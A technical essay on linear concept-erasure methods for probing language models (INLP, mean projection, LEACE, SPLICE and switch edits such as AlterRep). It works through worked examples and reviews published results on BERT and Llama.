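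For the other half, suppose there are two labels with different mean states, μ₁ and μ₀. Under log loss, the best constant predictor gives label 1 its overall frequency p. The gradient of the expected loss with respect to the predictor's weights at that point is

−p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

This is zero only if the means are equal. Otherwise, moving the weights slightly towards μ₁ − μ₀ reduces the loss, so the constant predictor is not the best linear one.

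The theorem covers loss but not accuracy. Suppose four states with one label have readings of 3, −1, −1 and −1 along some direction, and four with another label all have readings of 0. Both means are zero, so a linear classifier trained on these readings with log loss would give them zero weight. Yet a cut at −0.5 would classify seven of the eight correctly. He, Li and colleagues (2026) make the related point in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that some linear scores can still rank the classes better than chance after the means are equal.

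### The smallest edit

Many edits make the means equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the states least. Let μ be the mean state, Σ the covariance matrix of the states, and S the square root of Σ. The eraser is

r(h) = h − S P S⁻¹ (h − μ)

Multiplying h − μ by S⁻¹ rescales the states so that they vary equally in all directions. P then keeps only the part along directions in which the rescaled states covary with the labels. Multiplying by S returns this part to the original scale, and the formula subtracts it from h. If some directions have no variance, a pseudoinverse replaces S⁻¹.

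For two labels with a difference in means d, the formula simplifies to

r(h) = h − d × [dᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d]

The fraction measures how far the state extends along Σ⁻¹d, the direction a least-squares classifier would use, and the edit subtracts that amount along d. INLP uses a classifier's direction for both measuring and subtracting, while mean projection uses the difference in means for both.

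In the four-state example, d is (0, 2) and the classifier's direction is proportional to (−1, 1). LEACE changes each state (h₁, h₂) to (h₁, h₁) by subtracting h₂ − h₁ from the second entry. Both labels then have the same two states, (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Mean projection sets every second entry to zero, which gives an average squared change of 2. LEACE's average squared change is 1, because it replaces the second entry with the best estimate of it from the first.

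Belrose and colleagues prove that LEACE makes the smallest average squared change of any affine eraser (a matrix multiplication plus a fixed shift) that makes the means equal. This holds for ordinary Euclidean distance and for distances that weight some directions more than others. For k labels, LEACE removes at most k − 1 directions. On BERT, with 18 part-of-speech tags, it removed 17. INLP removed 360 over 20 rounds, and the tags could still be predicted more accurately than by always guessing the most common one.

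The smallest edit is not necessarily selective. LEACE removes the average difference between nouns and verbs from every linear reading of a state, including readings of other properties that differ between them. Erasure can therefore harm a network that uses only a correlated property. Some edited states may also be unusual even if the edits are small on average. When Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to every layer in turn, some models' states grew until the computation failed, so they had to blend LEACE with an orthogonal projection, which cannot lengthen a state.

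### The replication

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the BERT experiments with INLP, mean projection and LEACE. They tested only dependency labels and the two sets of part-of-speech tags, because the data for the other properties were unavailable. The figures below come from a single run on unmasked text. Each cell gives accuracy after targeted erasure, then after removing the same number of random directions. Without edits, accuracy was 94.12%.

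| Eraser | Dependency label | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.74 / 4.67 | 14.6 / 4.86 | 72.95 / 90.21 |
| Mean projection | 79.49 / 93.98 | 65.39 / 93.85 | 86.87 / 94.05 |
| LEACE | 86.82 / 93.71 | 70.96 / 94.01 | 90.18 / 93.95 |

With INLP, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues correctly conclude that INLP cannot establish a causal link for these two, but the control also failed for a simpler reason. INLP removed 779 directions for dependency labels, counting one for each label in each round. Many of these overlapped, so the number of independent directions in the test states fell by only 629, from 739 to 110. Random directions almost never overlap like this. Removing 779 random directions from a 768-dimensional space therefore sets every state to zero, and BERT makes the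 same prediction each time.

BERT therefore scores 4.67% accuracy with no information. The original masked experiment reached this figure after removing 820 directions, whether they were chosen by INLP or at random. In the replication, the random control for dependency labels was bound to do at least about as much damage as INLP, however important those labels were. The control for fine-grained parts of speech had nearly the same problem, since removing 765 random directions leaves only three. In the original study, INLP stopped after 13 rounds and easily passed this control, in which random removal left accuracy at 56.47%. The replication ran four more rounds, which made INLP fail the control.

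Mean projection and LEACE passed the control for all three properties. Erasing dependency labels with LEACE lowered accuracy by about 7 points, compared with 87 in the original study. The order of the properties also changed, with fine parts of speech now mattering most (a loss of 23 points) and coarse ones least (a loss of 4). BERT's predictions do seem to depend on directions that carry grammatical information, as Elazar and colleagues claimed, but INLP greatly overestimated the effect. Masking the words gave similar results. LEACE lowered accuracy by 9 points for dependency labels, 19 for fine parts of speech and 7 for coarse ones, while the random edits lowered it by less than half a point.

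These random controls match the number of directions removed but not the size of the change. For dependency labels, the cosine similarity between original and edited states (1 if they point the same way) averaged 0.83 after mean projection and 0.92 after LEACE. It was 0.97 for both random controls, so the targeted edits changed the states more. The INLP runs provide a fairer comparison. Removing 240 random directions, the control for coarse parts of speech, lowered the similarity to 0.83 but left word-prediction accuracy at 90.21%. Mean projection and LEACE both reduced accuracy further, although they changed the states no more by the same measure. The evidence for dependency labels therefore holds under a stricter control than the one in the table.

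The two methods that passed give different estimates of the effect. Removing dependency labels with mean projection lowered BERT's score by almost 15 points, twice as much as with LEACE. Yet a new probe was 14.33% accurate after either edit, compared with 11.44% for always guessing the most common label, so mean projection had not removed more of what a linear probe could detect. Its extra drop probably came from damage to other information, which may also account for some of the 7-point drop with LEACE.

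Belrose and colleagues found a similar gap when they erased parts of speech from every layer of larger language models. LLaMA-7B's error, measured in bits per byte of text, was 0.69 both with no edit and after random removal. It rose to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with spectral attribute removal, a method equivalent to mean projection when there are two labels. They write that using spectral attribute removal alone would have overestimated the effect of parts of speech.

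The LEACE paper takes its result as strong evidence that language models rely heavily on parts of speech, but its own baseline is a reason for caution. For Pythia models, a predictor that uses only token frequencies would score 2.66, where higher is worse. After LEACE, three of the four Pythia models did worse than that, with Pythia-6.9B scoring 3.57. A model that has lost only parts of speech should still be able to use the topic of a text or the names in it to improve its predictions, so repeated erasure had evidently disrupted much more than grammar.

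The choice of erasure method can also change where a property seems to matter. When Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from one BERT layer at a time, INLP did the most damage at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11.

### What linear erasure leaves behind

Making the means equal removes only what a linear predictor can use to reduce its loss. If half the nouns had a reading of −1 along some direction, the other half had 1, and all verbs had 0, the means would be equal, but squaring the readings would separate nouns from verbs perfectly. Ravfogel and colleagues found that erasing gender from word vectors with INLP reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. Haghighatkhah and colleagues reported 81.6% nonlinear accuracy after mean projection. A different nonlinear classifier did no better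 than chance on the INLP vectors, so one such classifier can fail even when the information is still there.

A property can also disappear from a data set as a whole but remain within parts of it. Ravfogel and colleagues give the example of biographies in which gender is no longer linearly predictable overall but is still predictable among nurses. A nonlinear network could identify the profession and then predict gender with a different rule for each one. He and colleagues found this pattern in chest X-rays, where chest tubes remained detectable after LEACE among patients with the same diagnosis. They also note that LEACE guarantees equal means only on the data used to fit it. This may be why, in the replication, new probes on BERT stayed slightly above the majority rate for dependency labels and fine parts of speech, though not for coarse ones.

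The information that erasure leaves behind matters less at BERT's final hidden state, because the word-prediction layer computes each word's score linearly. After exact erasure, each word has the same average score on nouns as on verbs. But BERT chooses the word with the highest score, and that choice can still depend on the part of speech.

When an edit is made in an earlier layer, the rest of the network processes the edited state nonlinearly. Elazar and colleagues erased coarse parts of speech from one layer and then trained probes on the layers after it. When the words were visible and the edit was in any of the first seven layers, the later probes scored only 6–13 points lower than on an unedited network. Later layers could have recomputed the tags from what was left, since a state that still identifies the word "dog" also indicates that it is probably a noun. If word prediction survives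 an edit to an early layer, BERT may still be using parts of speech that later layers recovered.

Nonlinear erasers do not yet solve this. Belrose and colleagues report that an eraser designed against one family of nonlinear classifiers generally fails against others. They conjecture that no practical method can block all nonlinear classifiers without destroying other information, unless we know in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, a state could hold a property in encrypted form, and an eraser would have to break the encryption to find what to remove.

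## Erasing a concept the classifier never used

Amnesic probing treats a drop in accuracy after a concept is erased as evidence that the network was using it. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) tested this inference on classifiers trained not to use the concept. When the concept was correlated with the task label, erasing it with INLP reduced these classifiers' accuracy to chance or close to it, so amnesic probing would have wrongly indicated that they used the concept.

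In this setting, each input has one label for the main task, such as a person's profession, and another for a concept the classifier should ignore, such as gender. An ideal eraser would remove the features that change when the person's gender changes and leave the features for profession alone. INLP relies on a probe to find the gender features, and the probe can misidentify them if most people in a profession have the same gender.

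### A perfect probe can still tilt

Kumar and colleagues prove that a gender probe can use profession even when gender's own features already give it 100% accuracy. Their lemma is about maximum-margin probes, which are linear classifiers whose margin, the distance between the boundary and the nearest training state, is as large as possible.

The lemma assumes conditions that favour the probe. The concept and the task occupy separate entries of the state, the concept's entries separate its two labels perfectly, and the states are centred on zero. A few training states lie nearest to the boundary of the best probe that uses only the concept's entries. If the task's entries could also separate the concept labels of those states, the maximum-margin probe gives the task's entries some weight.

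The proof tilts the concept-only probe towards the task's entries by a small angle θ. For the states nearest the boundary, this multiplies the concept's contribution by cos θ, reducing it by a fraction of roughly θ²/2, and adds a contribution from the task proportional to sin θ, or roughly θ. When θ is small enough, the gain exceeds the loss, so these states move further from the boundary. Some other states may move closer, but they started outside the old margin, and a small enough tilt keeps them there. The tilted probe therefore has a wider margin, so the concept-only probe is not the maximum-margin probe.

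In an invented data set, each state has the form (profession, gender). Two men have the states (0.75, 1) and (−0.5, 2), and two women have (−0.75, −1) and (0.5, −2). A probe that uses only the second entry classifies all four correctly with a margin of 1, and the states closest to its boundary are (0.75, 1) and (−0.75, −1). The sign of the first entry also gives the right gender for those two states, but the wrong gender for the other two. A probe along (0.6, 0.8) gives 1.25 and 1.3 for the men and −1.25 and −1.3 for the women. It is no more accurate, but its margin is 1.25. No probe can have a larger margin, because (0.75, 1) and (−0.75, −1) are 2.5 apart and the margin can be at most half that distance.

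When the concept occupies a single entry, the condition on the nearest states is also necessary for the probe to tilt. The same result holds with the roles reversed, so a maximum-margin profession classifier can put unnecessary weight on gender. But the proofs do not cover most probes as researchers train them, because logistic regression approaches the maximum-margin solution only on separable data and after very long training. Only experiments can show whether real probes tilt.

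### Two people with the same profession

Suppose a profession classifier reads only the sign of the first entry, so it ignores gender completely. INLP trains the probe above and projects out its direction, (0.6, 0.8). Two new people have the same profession reading but different genders:

(0.5, 1) − 1.1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.16, 0.12)

(0.5, −1) + 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

The classifier gave both people the same answer before the edit but gives them different answers after it. The classifier itself has not changed, but the edit has added gender information to the entry it reads. In general, the edit replaces the profession reading p with 0.64p − 0.48g, where g is the gender reading. If g is 1 or −1, gender alone decides the answer whenever p is between −0.75 and 0.75.

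More rounds of INLP cannot undo this, because later projections cannot restore the information that earlier ones discarded. Kumar and colleagues prove that the mixing occurs whenever the probe has weight on both the concept's features and the task's. If the probe has weight only on the task's features, which they consider unlikely, the first projection damages those features and leaves the concept's untouched.

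The random-direction control would probably not catch this error. In a state with hundreds of entries, a random direction hardly overlaps with profession, so removing that direction would do little damage. INLP would do much more damage, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the classifier used gender.

The other control in the BERT experiments, returning the correct labels, could also mislead. If gender and profession agree for 80% of people, a retrained layer can predict profession correctly 80% of the time from the gender label alone.

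### Testing with clean classifiers

Kumar and colleagues call a classifier clean if it does not use the concept. They built one by training only on examples with the same value of the concept, as Ravichander and colleagues had done with tense. They used three real data sets and one artificial one.

| Data | Main task | Concept | Value in clean training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence contradicts another | Negation words, such as "nobody" or "never" | No negation words |
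| Twitter-PAN16 | Whether a tweet mentions another user | Author's gender | Female |
| Twitter-AAE | Whether a tweet is positive or negative | Author's race, inferred from wording and location | Non-Hispanic white |
| Synthetic text | Whether a text contains number words | Length of the text | One length |

For the real data, they fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model closely related to BERT, together with a linear classifier. For the synthetic text, they summed the GloVe vectors of the words. They then froze everything and ran about 20 rounds of INLP, each removing one direction, on data in which both labels varied.

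In INLP's data, κ (kappa) measures how closely the two labels are related. It is the share of examples on which the labels agree. At κ = 0.5, neither label helps predict the other, and at κ = 1 they always agree.

A clean classifier should have been unaffected, whatever the value of κ. On the synthetic text, accuracy eventually fell to chance (50%) at every value tested, and it fell faster when κ was higher. On MultiNLI, it fell to chance at every value except 0.5. On the two Twitter data sets, accuracy fell below 60% when the labels were correlated. Removing about 20 directions from RoBERTa's 768-dimensional states was enough to do this. In the BERT experiments, by contrast, INLP had removed nearly the whole space for some properties.

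The real data sets do not quite match the lemma's setting. At κ = 0.5, a new probe for the concept was only about 50% accurate, which suggests that the fine-tuned states contained little or no linear information about it. At higher values, the probe's accuracy unsurprisingly rose with κ, because the probe could predict the concept from the task. Only the synthetic text had features for both labels that gave 100% accuracy.

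The experiments also show a problem with INLP's stopping rule. Suppose κ is 0.8, the concept's two values are equally common, and an edit has removed all of the concept's own features. A probe can still predict the concept with 80% accuracy from the task features. Because this is well above the majority rate of 50%, the researcher continues erasing, although the only information left to remove is about the task.

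Ravfogel and colleagues had suggested stopping when accuracy on the main task drops. Kumar and colleagues tested this on the synthetic text by changing only the length of a text and measuring how much the classifier's predicted probability moved. At κ = 0.8, accuracy first dropped within seven rounds of INLP. By then, changing the length moved the probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the edits. Stopping at that point therefore left a classifier that depended on the concept more than the original did, as expected from the two-person example.

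Training a classifier on data with only one value of a concept gives it no reason to use that concept, but it may still respond to the concept when the value varies. Kumar and colleagues could check this directly on the synthetic text. For the real data, the main evidence that the classifier ignores the concept is the probe's 50% accuracy at κ = 0.5.

### A score for real text

Nobody can change the gender of a tweet's author and keep everything else fixed, so Kumar and colleagues propose a spuriousness score for real data. It uses the examples on which the two labels go against the usual correlation, such as contradictions without negation words. If a classifier's accuracy on these examples is A, and a clean classifier's is A*, the score is

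|1 − A/A*|

If the clean classifier gets 90% of these examples right and another classifier gets 63%, the second classifier's score is 1 − 0.63/0.90 = 0.3. A classifier that relies on negation words will do badly on these examples, so it will have a high score.

On synthetic text, the spuriousness score correlated with sensitivity to length at 0.83 when 10% of the labels were wrong and at 0.95 when 30% were. The reported p-values imply that each correlation was computed from only six points. Probes can be given the same score by swapping the roles of the two labels. Early in the synthetic runs, the length probes scored close to 1, the maximum, so they must have got the length wrong on nearly every text where the labels disagreed. This means they were mostly detecting the number words.

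A high score can also come from damage to the classifier's ability to do the task. In the example above, a classifier that guesses would get 50% of the unusual examples right and score 1 − 0.50/0.90 = 0.44, even though it doesn't use the concept. Accuracy on the usual examples can distinguish the two cases, because it stays high for a classifier that relies on the concept but not for one that guesses.

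Adversarial removal trains a network so that a probe trained alongside it cannot predict the concept. When applied to a clean MultiNLI classifier, it raised the classifier's spuriousness score.

### Exact erasure mixes them too

LEACE does not depend on a maximum-margin probe, so one might expect it to avoid the problem. Suppose a state is (t, c), where t is the task label and c is the concept label. Each label is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the two agree 80% of the time. The mean of t is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 when c is 1 and −0.6 when c is −1, so the mean states for the two concept labels are (0.6, 1) and (−0.6, −1).

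In this case, the formula in *LEACE* measures only c, so there is no tilt in the direction it reads. But it has to make the two means equal, and they differ in the task entry as well as the concept entry. It therefore subtracts c × (0.6, 1):

(t, c) → (t − 0.6c, 0)

The concept's entry is now zero and the two means are equal, so LEACE's guarantee holds. But the task entry has four possible values, and each one reveals both labels:

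| Task, concept | Share of examples | Task entry after LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 40% | 0.4 |
| 1, −1 | 10% | 1.6 |
| −1, 1 | 10% | −1.6 |
| −1, −1 | 40% | −0.4 |

A nonlinear classifier can recover the concept perfectly. Even a threshold at zero predicts it with 80% accuracy, because the sign still gives the task label. The guarantee doesn't rule this out, since it applies to loss, not accuracy.

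A classifier that reads the sign of the task entry still gets all four cases right, but its confidence now depends on the concept. On less clear-cut inputs, its answers can change. For the two people in the earlier example, (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1), the same edit changes the task entries to −0.1 and 1.1, so the classifier gives them different answers, as it did after INLP.

In this example, LEACE adds −(2κ − 1)c to the task entry. With balanced data, κ is 0.5 and this term is zero, so the edit does not affect a clean classifier. A researcher could therefore fit the eraser to examples in which the two labels are unrelated. But on ordinary text, a probe could still predict the concept from the task with 80% accuracy, so the edit would not meet the usual standard for erasure.

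An edit that makes a concept unpredictable must also remove information about anything that correlates with it. This conflicts with testing whether a classifier uses the concept, because for that test the edit should remove only the concept's own features, even if the concept remains predictable. Balanced data is better for the test, but it requires labels for the correlated property and cannot help with correlations nobody has noticed.

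### Preserving the task

A different remedy is to build the task into the eraser. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, propose SPLICE, which looks for a matrix P that satisfies two conditions for centred states h:

P Cov(h, concept) = 0

P Cov(h, task) = Cov(h, task)

The first is LEACE's condition. The second requires each entry of the state to keep its covariance with the task label. Among the matrices that satisfy both, SPLICE uses the one that changes the states least on average.

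The four-case example shows what this does. Any linear edit that removes the direction (0.6, 1), and nothing else, leaves only the number t − 0.6c. The methods differ in where they put it:

- LEACE gives (t − 0.6c) × (1, 0).
- Mean projection gives (t − 0.6c) × (0.74, −0.44).
- SPLICE gives (t − 0.6c) × (1.56, 0.94).

SPLICE preserves the task covariance by enlarging the task entry, but it leaves the mixture of task and concept unchanged. It still changes the sign for one of the two people in the earlier example. It also changes the states more than LEACE does, with an average squared change of 2.13 compared with 1.36. The enlargement grows as the labels become more closely related, and at κ = 0.95 SPLICE multiplies t and the c mixed into it by more than five. If the labels always agree, no edit can meet both conditions. Holstege and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the task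 and concept directions do not overlap.

They also prove that all projections that remove the same directions lead to the same predictions if a researcher refits a linear classifier after the edit, without a penalty on large weights, and the best classifier is unique. In the example, the new classifier can rescale t − 0.6c. SPLICE therefore preserves no linear information that LEACE loses. The methods can differ when there is a penalty, or when the classifier stays frozen, as it must in a test of what an existing network uses.

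Holstege and colleagues tested frozen Llama models on prompts about professions, such as "the plumber wanted that". Each profession had one score for how strongly stereotypes link it to men and another for factual gender, which is high for "waiter" and low for "waitress". They erased the stereotype score from the last layer and measured how much each score affected the choice between "he" and "she". Each cell in the table gives the factor by which a one-unit increase in the stereotype score multiplies the odds of "he", then the same factor for factual gender. A factor of 1 means no effect. Spectral attribute removal is the generalisation of mean projection mentioned earlier.

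| Edit | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 / 15.71 | 3.84 / 20.2 | 3.98 / 19.02 |
| Spectral attribute removal | 0.80 / 5.90 | 0.84 / 4.81 | 0.87 / 3.50 |
| LEACE | 0.85 / 12.14 | 0.88 / 16.32 | 0.88 / 7.68 |
| SPLICE | 0.79 / 24.27 | 0.81 / 33.24 | 0.82 / 13.43 |

Holstege and colleagues write that SPLICE increased or preserved the effect of factual gender. It did so in the Llama 2 models, but in Llama 3 the factor for factual gender fell by almost 30%. An increase is welcome if the aim is a model that relies on facts and not stereotypes, but in a causal test it is a side effect, because a selective edit would leave that factor unchanged. By that standard, LEACE did better than SPLICE on both Llama 2 models but worse on Llama 3.

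After erasure, all nine stereotype factors were slightly below 1, so if two professions had the same factual score, the one with the stronger male stereotype was now slightly less likely to get "he". The four-case example has the same reversal, because t − 0.6c falls as c rises. A researcher who looked only at the stereotype factor might not realise that some of the change came from this overcorrection.

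Accuracy after SPLICE is also a poor test of whether the network relied on the concept, because SPLICE preserves the covariance between hidden states and task labels by design, so accuracy may hold up even if it did. Holstege and colleagues say that they have no theory of when preserving this covariance should help, and that SPLICE sometimes fails in middle layers. The best evidence for SPLICE comes from classifiers refitted with a penalty, where its accuracy advantage grew as the task and concept became more closely related.

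### Did the tests retrain the classifier?

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) object that critics of concept removal, including Kumar and colleagues, have tested whether a model can be fine-tuned to use a property after its removal, rather than whether an existing model already uses the property, which is what causal probing is meant to determine.

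This objection does not apply to the main INLP experiments, because Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned their classifiers before erasure, then kept both the encoder and the classifier frozen while INLP ran. The falls towards chance and the 25-point sensitivity to length both come from these frozen classifiers.

The classifier was retrained after every projection only in an additional experiment. Retraining reduced the damage, since a new classifier can partly adapt to the mixed features, but accuracy still fell by more than 20% on the data sets tested when κ was above 0.8. On the synthetic text at κ = 0.8, sensitivity to length was about 10 points when accuracy first dropped.

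Canby and colleagues are right that Kumar and colleagues tested a narrow range of models and methods. The models were classifiers fine-tuned for a single task, not a general language model responding to prompts, and the frozen results cover only linear removal by INLP. Canby and colleagues also accept the warning about correlated data. To measure an edit's side effects, they train separate probes on examples selected so that the two properties are independent.

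The clean-classifier test is a useful control when a researcher can train a second network. If the same erasure harms a clean classifier as much as the original, the drop in performance is not evidence that the original used the concept. The test is rarely practical for a pretrained language model. A researcher can leave negation words out of a few thousand training examples, but cannot easily pretrain a comparable model on text that contains only singular nouns.

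## Deleting grammatical number or switching it

A researcher who cannot train a clean second model can still check what an edit did to the hidden state. Canby and colleagues do this for BERT with validation probes, which are separate from the probes that guide the edits. They use the validation probes to compare erasure with switches, edits that try to change a property's value, for example by making a singular subject plural.

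Canby and colleagues test edits on subject-verb agreement. Given "The boy with the keys ___ the door", BERT should prefer "locks" to "lock". The edits target the number of the subject, "boy", but the researchers also track the number of the noun just before the verb, "keys". Only the subject determines the verb form in English, so editing the subject's number should not affect information about "keys". Without edits, BERT preferred the correct form in 98.62% of sentences.

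The sentences came from Wikipedia, and about 17% had a bystander noun. In these, the bystander's number was correlated with the subject's. The bystander was plural in about one in seven test sentences with a singular subject, but in more than a quarter of those with a plural subject. A probe for the subject's number could therefore rely partly on the bystander, as Kumar and colleagues had warned. Canby and colleagues dropped sentences from the validation probes' training data until the correlation was gone. They left the correlation in the training data for the probes that guide the edits, because researchers often can't remove it.

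In the final layer, the validation probes were 99.4% accurate for the subject's number and 88.4% for the bystander's. About 81.5% of bystanders are singular, so a probe that always predicted "singular" would be nearly as accurate as the bystander probe. The bystander probe may therefore miss some of the damage an edit does.

### Scoring an edit

For a switch, completeness is the probability that the validation probe gives to the new value, averaged over all test sentences. Erasure should leave the probe with no preference. If p is the probability it gives to "singular", the completeness of an erasure is

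1 − 2 × |p − 0.5|

This is 1 when the probe is at 50:50 and 0 when it is certain either way.

Intervention selectivity measures how little the bystander probe's output changes, relative to the largest possible change. Suppose the probe gives "keys" a 0.9 probability of being plural before the edit and 0.6 afterwards. The probability fell by 0.3 out of a possible 0.9, so the score is 1 − 0.3/0.9 = 0.67.

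An edit that does nothing is perfectly selective, and an edit that overwrites the whole state can be perfectly complete. Canby and colleagues therefore combine completeness C and selectivity S in a harmonic mean, which they call reliability:

2CS / (C + S)

AlterRep, one of the methods that switch grammatical number, had a completeness of 1.0000 and a selectivity of 0.7162. The harmonic mean of the two scores is 2 × 0.7162 / 1.7162 = 0.8346. This mean is zero if either score is zero.

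### The edits

The two erasers were INLP and RLACE. RLACE searches for directions whose removal leaves a linear classifier as inaccurate as possible.

AlterRep first runs INLP. Along each classifier's direction, it then adds a reading on the side of the new value, with a size of α times the original reading. In the toy network from the first section, "The manager" had a reading of 4, and projection left the state (1.6, −1.2). With α = 0.5, AlterRep continues to

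(1.6, −1.2) − 0.5 × 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.4, −2.8)

The reading is now −2, on the plural side.

The gradient-based edits use a nonlinear probe, whose gradient shows how a small change to each entry of the hidden state would affect the probe's output. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every entry up or down by the same amount ε, in whichever direction makes the probe more likely to predict the new value. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes 40 smaller steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and keeping every entry within ε of its starting value. AutoAttack combines several related methods.

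All three are adversarial attacks, which researchers developed to make classifiers give wrong answers. They could therefore fool the probe that guides them without changing anything BERT uses. An independently trained validation probe can catch some of these cases.

### The final layer

The table gives each edit's scores at the strength that made it most reliable.

| Edit | Type | Completeness | Intervention selectivity | Reliability |
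|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear switch | 1.0000 | 0.7162 | 0.8346 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear switch | 0.8923 | 0.3994 | 0.5518 |
| AutoAttack | Nonlinear switch | 0.8433 | 0.3692 | 0.5136 |
| PGD | Nonlinear switch | 0.7343 | 0.3897 | 0.5092 |
| INLP | Linear erasure | 0.3308 | 0.7792 | 0.4644 |
| RLACE | Linear erasure | 0.2961 | 0.7782 | 0.4290 |

After INLP, the validation probe still gave one of the two grammatical numbers an average probability of about 83%. The gradient-based edits were much more complete but did more damage to the bystander property. An edit that left the bystander probe at 50:50 on every sentence would have a selectivity of at least 0.5. All three gradient-based edits scored below 0.4, so they did more damage than removing the bystander information would have. The bystander probe must often have changed its answer or become much more certain of it.

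Canby and colleagues also passed the edited states to BERT's output layer. For most edit strengths, AlterRep lowered accuracy by nearly 100 percentage points, so BERT preferred the wrong verb form almost every time. General damage cannot explain this, because a model that had lost the subject's number would still be right about half the time. The effect of switching is easier to distinguish from general damage than the effect of erasure, because switching should cause a particular error rather than just worse performance.

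They found that more reliable edits usually had larger effects on accuracy, and took this as support for their measure. But the comparison between switches and erasers is uneven, because a perfect switch should reduce BERT's accuracy to zero, while a perfect eraser should reduce it only to chance.

A more serious problem with drawing conclusions from the final layer is that the hidden state at the masked position already contains BERT's choice of verb. That choice is nearly always correct, so the subject's number and the chosen verb's number nearly always match. A probe trained to predict one could be detecting the other, and AlterRep may have changed the verb choice directly instead of the information BERT used to make it. Editing earlier layers would be a better test, but Canby and colleagues measured the effect on accuracy only for the final layer.

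Canby and colleagues found that gradient-based edits were the most reliable in layers 1–9 and AlterRep in layers 10–12, while the erasers came last in nearly every layer. FGSM and PGD in layer 4 had the best balance of completeness and selectivity in the study. They suggest that BERT may represent number nonlinearly in early layers and more linearly near the output. If so, evidence for linear directions in the final layer may not apply to earlier ones.

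### Why did erasure score so low?

AlterRep and INLP use the same classifiers and have similar selectivity, but AlterRep's completeness is 1.00 and INLP's is 0.33. Canby and colleagues attribute the gap to the fact that no English sentence has a subject without number, so an erased state corresponds to no input. A switched state does have a natural counterpart, because replacing "boy" with "boys" gives a real sentence. They conclude that the problem is probably erasure itself rather than anything specific to INLP or RLACE.

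They also suggest that the validation probes may perform badly on erased states because the probes were trained only on unedited ones. They treat this as part of the same explanation, but it would change what the low scores mean. The erasure failed if grammatical number is still in the state, but it may have worked if number is gone and the probe is misclassifying a kind of state it wasn't trained on.

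Completeness cannot distinguish these cases. Suppose the probe gave "singular" a probability of 0.83 for every erased state, whether the subject had been "boy" or "boys". Completeness would be only 0.34, even though the probe's output would contain no information about the original number. Training a new probe on the erased states would show whether the number was still recoverable. Canby and colleagues deliberately don't do this, because BERT itself is frozen and can't adapt to the edited states. This is a good reason not to retrain the probe when predicting BERT's behaviour, but it leaves the cause of the low scores unknown.

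INLP and RLACE had higher completeness with linear validation probes than with nonlinear ones, which suggests that these linear erasers left some information about number in a nonlinear form. The same result could also arise if nonlinear probes respond less predictably to unfamiliar states.

Another part of the gap comes from the scoring rule. A switch scores almost 1 if it lands anywhere well inside the new value's side of the boundary, but an erasure has to land on the boundary itself. Suppose a probe computes the log-odds of plural, which is the logarithm of the probability of plural divided by the probability of singular, and real plurals have log-odds of 6. A switch that misses this target by 1.6 lands at 4.4, where the probability of plural is still 0.99. An erasure that misses its target of 0 by the same amount has a completeness of only 0.34. In this example, equal errors receive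 very different scores, although Canby and colleagues say that their framework does not favour either type of edit.

AlterRep's perfect score is also a reason to doubt that switched states are natural. The validation probe misclassifies about 0.6% of real sentences, giving the correct number a probability of at most 0.5, so its average probability for the correct number on real sentences cannot exceed about 0.997. After AlterRep, its average for the new number was 1.0000. The edit probably pushed many states further from the probe's boundary than those of real sentences, so it may not reproduce the hidden state of a real sentence with "boys".

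Some English sentences also leave the subject's number open. For example, "The sheep near the gate ___" could continue with "is" or "are". The subject here is ambiguous rather than numberless, but the scoring rule only requires the probe's output to favor neither number. If the validation probes gave about 50:50 for these sentences but not for states edited with INLP, that would be better evidence that the erasure had failed. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), which covers fifteen languages, notes that Chinese has no grammatical number. A multilingual model would therefore produce real states for subjects without number, although these would differ from English states in many other ways.

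An erased state may not need to match any sentence. *MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) develops a theory in which an ideal eraser sends a state and its counterpart with the other value to the same point. Suppose singular readings average 4 and plural readings average −1, and the eraser subtracts the average for the state's own number. A singular reading of 4.5 and a plural reading of −0.5 both become 0.5. Adding the plural average to the erased singular state then switches it to plural, with a reading of −0.5. The value 0.5 represents what the singular and plural versions have in common, not a subject without number.

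On this account, erasure can remove grammatical number completely and still produce states that BERT and the validation probes handle badly. The theory makes the simplifying assumption that a classifier can identify the original value without error. Saillenfest tests the method on fairness and text generation, not on verb agreement.

Testing two erasers also doesn't settle whether erasure in general is at fault. Canby and colleagues did not test mean projection or LEACE, which Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found more targeted than INLP. Running them with the same validation probes would show how much of the gap comes from the choice of eraser.

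### Paired inputs instead of validation probes

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures the same two qualities through the model's output. For example, the researchers take part of the hidden state from a prompt about Tokyo and patch it into Llama2-7B as it processes "Paris is in the continent of". If that part encodes the continent, the answer should change to "Asia". The same patch in "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as "French". One score is the share of cases in which the target attribute changes as intended, and the other is the share in which the remaining attributes stay the same.

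Huang and colleagues use values from real inputs because most possible edits create values that no input produces. But as with any subspace patch, combining those values with the rest of the hidden state may still create a state that no input produces.

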